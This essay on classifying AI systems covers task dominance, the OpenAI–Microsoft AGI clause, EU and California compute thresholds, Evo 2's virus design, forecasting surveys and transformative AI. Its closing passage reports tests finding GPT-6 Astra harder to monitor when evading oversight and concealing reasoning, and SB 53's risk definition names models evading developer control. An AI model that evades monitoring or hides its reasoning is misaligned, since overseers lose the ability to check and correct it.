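Some comparisons don't require an answer to that question. Suppose there are only two tasks, each scored from 0 to 10. System X scores 9 and 1, system Y scores 1 and 9, and system Z scores 10 and 10. A typical person scores 6 on both. If the first task gets a weight of *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the totals are

X = 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*

Y = 1*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*

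Z = 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10

| Weight on first task | X | Y | Z | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 8.2 | 10 | 6 |

Z is stronger than X, Y and the person whatever the weights, so decision theorists would say it "dominates" them. Z would still come first if an examiner changed the units, for instance by squaring every score on the first task, because a higher score would stay higher. The order of X and Y depends on both the weights and the units. With equal weights, they tie at 5 on the original scores, but squaring the first task's scores puts X far ahead.

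Whether X is at human level also depends on the weights. Its total exceeds the person's only if the first task gets more than 62.5% of the weight. Counting the tasks on which X reaches human level, as the human-level scheme does, still involves a choice of weights, because it depends on how the tasks are listed. X matches the person on one task out of two, which isn't a majority. If an examiner split the first task into three similar ones, X would match the person on three out of four and count as strong. Epoch's index has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark in two would in effect double its weight.

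Dominance, where one system beats another on every task, would be rare if abilities were unrelated. With *n* independent tasks and no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)*ⁿ*, which is one in two for two tasks and one in 512 for ten. A strong common factor makes dominance much more likely. That is why people can often say that one language model is stronger than another, especially if it is several years newer, without deciding how much each task should count, though they can't do this when comparing a language model with the chess engine Stockfish.

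"Better than humans at everything" can therefore be well defined even though "at human level" isn't. It needs a list of tasks and a choice of people, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how to weigh chess against bookkeeping. "At human level" does require that decision for any system that is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, as every leading model of 2026 is. Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than we do is also meaningful on this reading, and a machine could prove it wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 did not, because it fell short of the professionals on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

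## What laws, contracts and forecasts need from a classification

In September 2026, OpenAI attached two labels to GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" started an argument about definitions but did not change how people could use the model. OpenAI also labeled Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, which under its safety framework means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing when it realized Astra could reach this threshold. It then limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

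This contrast supports the view that we should classify systems by what they can do and the effects of those abilities. On this view, a classification is useful only if it helps someone make a decision, such as whether to release a model or when to stop a payment, and this doesn't require ranking whole systems first. Contracts, laws and forecasts are good tests of this view because a bad label there has harmful consequences.

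### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies." The two companies therefore needed to know when AGI had arrived, but OpenAI's charter was too vague for a commercial agreement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes their attempts to settle the question. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

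According to documents that The Information described, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to count than cognitive tasks, but the agreement required only the ability to earn them, so somebody would still have had to predict sales. A narrow system that chose advertisements extremely well might pass, while one that outperformed people at everything might fail if competitors sold something just as good for less.

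Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Confirmation by the panel would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although those rights would expire after 2030 in any case. If OpenAI owed $5 billion for each year of the agreement, confirmation three years earlier would save it $15 billion. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

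Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the panel with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models would run through 2032. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a New Stack report in which Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing, saying that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

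If the 2025 terms had still applied, a formal declaration would have left the panel to decide a question with a lot of money at stake. Members who consulted Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results would have had to choose between 62.7% and 99.9%. A date leaves much less to argue about, but it works only if the parties no longer want the contract to depend on what the technology can do. A hospital that agrees to buy a scan-reading system once it is good enough can't use a date, but it can specify an error rate on a fixed set of scans.

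### Counting operations

Legislators can't use a date in place of capability, because they want to regulate dangerous models without burdening harmless ones. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the EU's AI Act classes systems as "high-risk" by their intended use, such as credit scoring, but assesses general-purpose models by their capabilities and potential impact. The article compares a general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine, which can be risky before anyone knows what aircraft it will go into.

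The Act's strictest duties for such models depend on "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The comparison is with other AI models instead of people, but it has the familiar drawback that an unchanged model could stop meeting the definition because newer models had overtaken it.

*Article 51* of the Act adds a simpler test. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is

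C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens, or small pieces of data, that it trained on. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the EU rules, attributes the same figure to Austria's regulator. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for dangerous abilities, secure them against hackers and report serious incidents.

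California's threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-405B is above the EU threshold but below California's. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a criterion that does not measure what their models can do.

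Computing power is at best a rough guide to capability. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The European Commission had not committed to changing it, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities.

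SB 53's rules for revising its definitions help explain why legislators still count the operations used to train a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, considering how far in advance developers can tell whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations meets these standards fairly well, and much better than a test such as "at human level on most cognitive tasks", which does badly. Nobody can check human-level performance before training, and the answer may depend on the test setup.

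Some proposed laws use human performance as a threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. That criterion alone would describe strong AI in the capability sense, a much lower standard than "superintelligence" usually implies. To meet the bill's definition, a system must also be autonomous and have the potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

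### Naming the dangerous abilities

SB 53 uses the number of training operations to decide which models to regulate, but it defines the danger by what a model might do. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to in certain ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify models with such abilities.

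OpenAI's "critical" label is one of these thresholds. Its 2025 framework also had a "high" threshold for biology, which a model reached if it gave novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than the tools available in 2021. This test involves people, but it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Because the baseline year is fixed, a better search engine in 2027 can't lower a model's grade.

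A list of dangerous abilities covers only those that someone thought of in advance. Mondaq's article suggests that the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos came from broader abilities, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it. Broad ability may therefore be a useful warning sign even for a regulator who cares only about particular dangers.

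How independently a system acts also matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that an agent following a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts on its own may need rigorous safety checks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and would give more limited systems some protection from that liability. He considers "human-level AI" too vague, but his own definition of full AGI requires all three properties at or above "top human capability."

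### A narrow model that writes DNA

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, generates DNA sequences. It can't answer a question in English, so it counts as weak under the human-level scheme. That same year, researchers at the institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from its original training data. A regulator worried about new pathogens still has more reason to watch a model like this than a general-purpose chatbot that is poor at biology.

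The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to reach the main EU or California threshold. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had a separate threshold for such models, one-thousandth of its general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

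| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Llama-3.1-405B | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| 2023 US order, most models | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| 2023 US order, mainly biological sequence data | 10²³ | Doesn't apply | Above |

A version of Evo 2 trained with 100 times as many operations would pass SB 53's numerical threshold, but the law might still not apply, because it covers only models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU rules for general-purpose models likewise exclude purely specialized systems, such as those for weather forecasting. This is sensible for most specialized systems, since a weather model is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a test of generality ignores the ability to design viruses, which could make a specialized system dangerous.

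### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, describes the new term as a better match for the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities," but defines it as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the statute, which covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. A spam filter, which is weak AI, predicts which messages are junk, so it also counts as Super Intelligence under the order.

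The order has had little legal effect because it kept the old definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. The main problem so far has been confusion. Giella found a State Department page that uses both terms, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence."

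A new definition could matter much more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send him a proposed definition that reflects the capabilities the order praises. If Congress replaced the old definition throughout federal law with one that only the most capable systems met, some rules that now cover simple systems would no longer apply to them.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

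Forecasters also need a classification so that they can agree on what they are predicting. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They asked both groups to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

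Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, machines should be able to do every occupation first, since some tasks aren't part of any paid job. The survey's designers couldn't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "every task."

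AI has advanced so quickly since then that the dates are now only of historical interest, but the gap still shows how much the wording of a forecast matters, even when both questions use human workers as the standard. Aguirre's March 2025 essay reported that skilled forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI within two to five years, with the qualification "by some definition." Adam Khoja's forecast of a score above 95% on the test in *A Definition of AGI* is easier to check because he specified the test.

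### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" classifies a system by its effect on society instead of comparing it with humans. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then head of the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left room for systems that lack many human abilities, so a narrow system that made energy almost free might qualify. A machine that matched people at everything might not qualify if it cost too much to run.

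Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organization, later made the idea more precise by specifying a tenfold increase in the world economy's growth rate. If the economy normally grows 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years, but at 30% it would double in less than three. This is a sensible event to forecast because anyone planning for such a change will care more about the growth than about how the machines compare with people.

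A model's effect would be a poor basis for licensing it. Nobody can see the effect until people have used the model widely, and the effect depends on prices, laws and what other companies sell. The $100 billion profit test had the same fault. Two identical models would get different grades if one went on sale and the other stayed in the laboratory.

### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, opposes using AGI to guide the whole field. The paper argues that the term creates an "illusion of consensus," because people who use it may want very different things. It also argues that vague goals lead to bad science. If researchers don't say what would count against a claim that their system is intelligent, almost any result can seem to support it.

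Their argument also applies to definitions that don't refer to humans. They criticize universal intelligence for treating a choice of values as a technical matter. This seems right, since someone who gives more weight to mathematics than to caring for the sick is judging what matters. They also criticize what they call "generality debt," which builds up when developers use a tool's flexibility as a reason to put off deciding what it is for. For example, developers may release a general chatbot before anyone has decided whether it should give medical advice, and then have to decide after patients have started relying on it.

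Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, use a variety of approaches, and give people outside the field a bigger say. They suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the goal if researchers do want a single shared one. This aim is worthier than matching human test scores but even harder to measure, so the case for specific goals is the stronger part of the paper. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they advise on what to build, not on how to classify existing systems.

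### When people have to be the standard

Some predictions need a comparison with people. Suppose a translation agency pays human translators $50 a document and could use a machine for $2. To predict whether it will switch, a forecaster has to know whether customers would accept the machine's work in place of the translators'. The machine's error rate per thousand words would help only if the forecaster also knew the translators' rate.

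A forecaster can predict what happens to translators by comparing machines with people at translation alone. Predicting unemployment across the economy takes more information, because people who lose one job look for another. A translator can retrain as a bookkeeper only while employers still want human bookkeepers, so the forecaster also has to know how much work is left that people do better or more cheaply than machines. People could keep some jobs even if machines outperformed them at everything, as long as machines were scarce or expensive. Still, the forecaster needs to distinguish machines that surpass people in one trade from machines that surpass them in nearly all, and a list of dangerous abilities would not show that difference.

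A system also has to be measured against people to find out whether they can still check its work. Suppose an older model makes a mistake in 10% of reports and a human reviewer catches 80% of them, so 2% of reports go out with an undetected mistake. A newer model makes mistakes in 4% of reports, but they are subtler and the reviewer catches only 25% of them, so 3% of reports go out with an undetected mistake. The newer model is better by any ordinary measure, yet more of its mistakes go undetected, which nobody could have predicted without testing the reviewer.

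The relevant human ability is checking a system's work, which can be much easier than doing it. A person who could never have found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture can run a program that verifies it. No such program exists for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so people may lose the ability to check at different times in different fields.

They may also find it harder to tell how a system reached its answer. Axios reports that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, although it still seemed to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious. A useful threshold for this problem would have to specify who monitors the model and with what tools, because a team with better software may easily follow a model that another reviewer can't.
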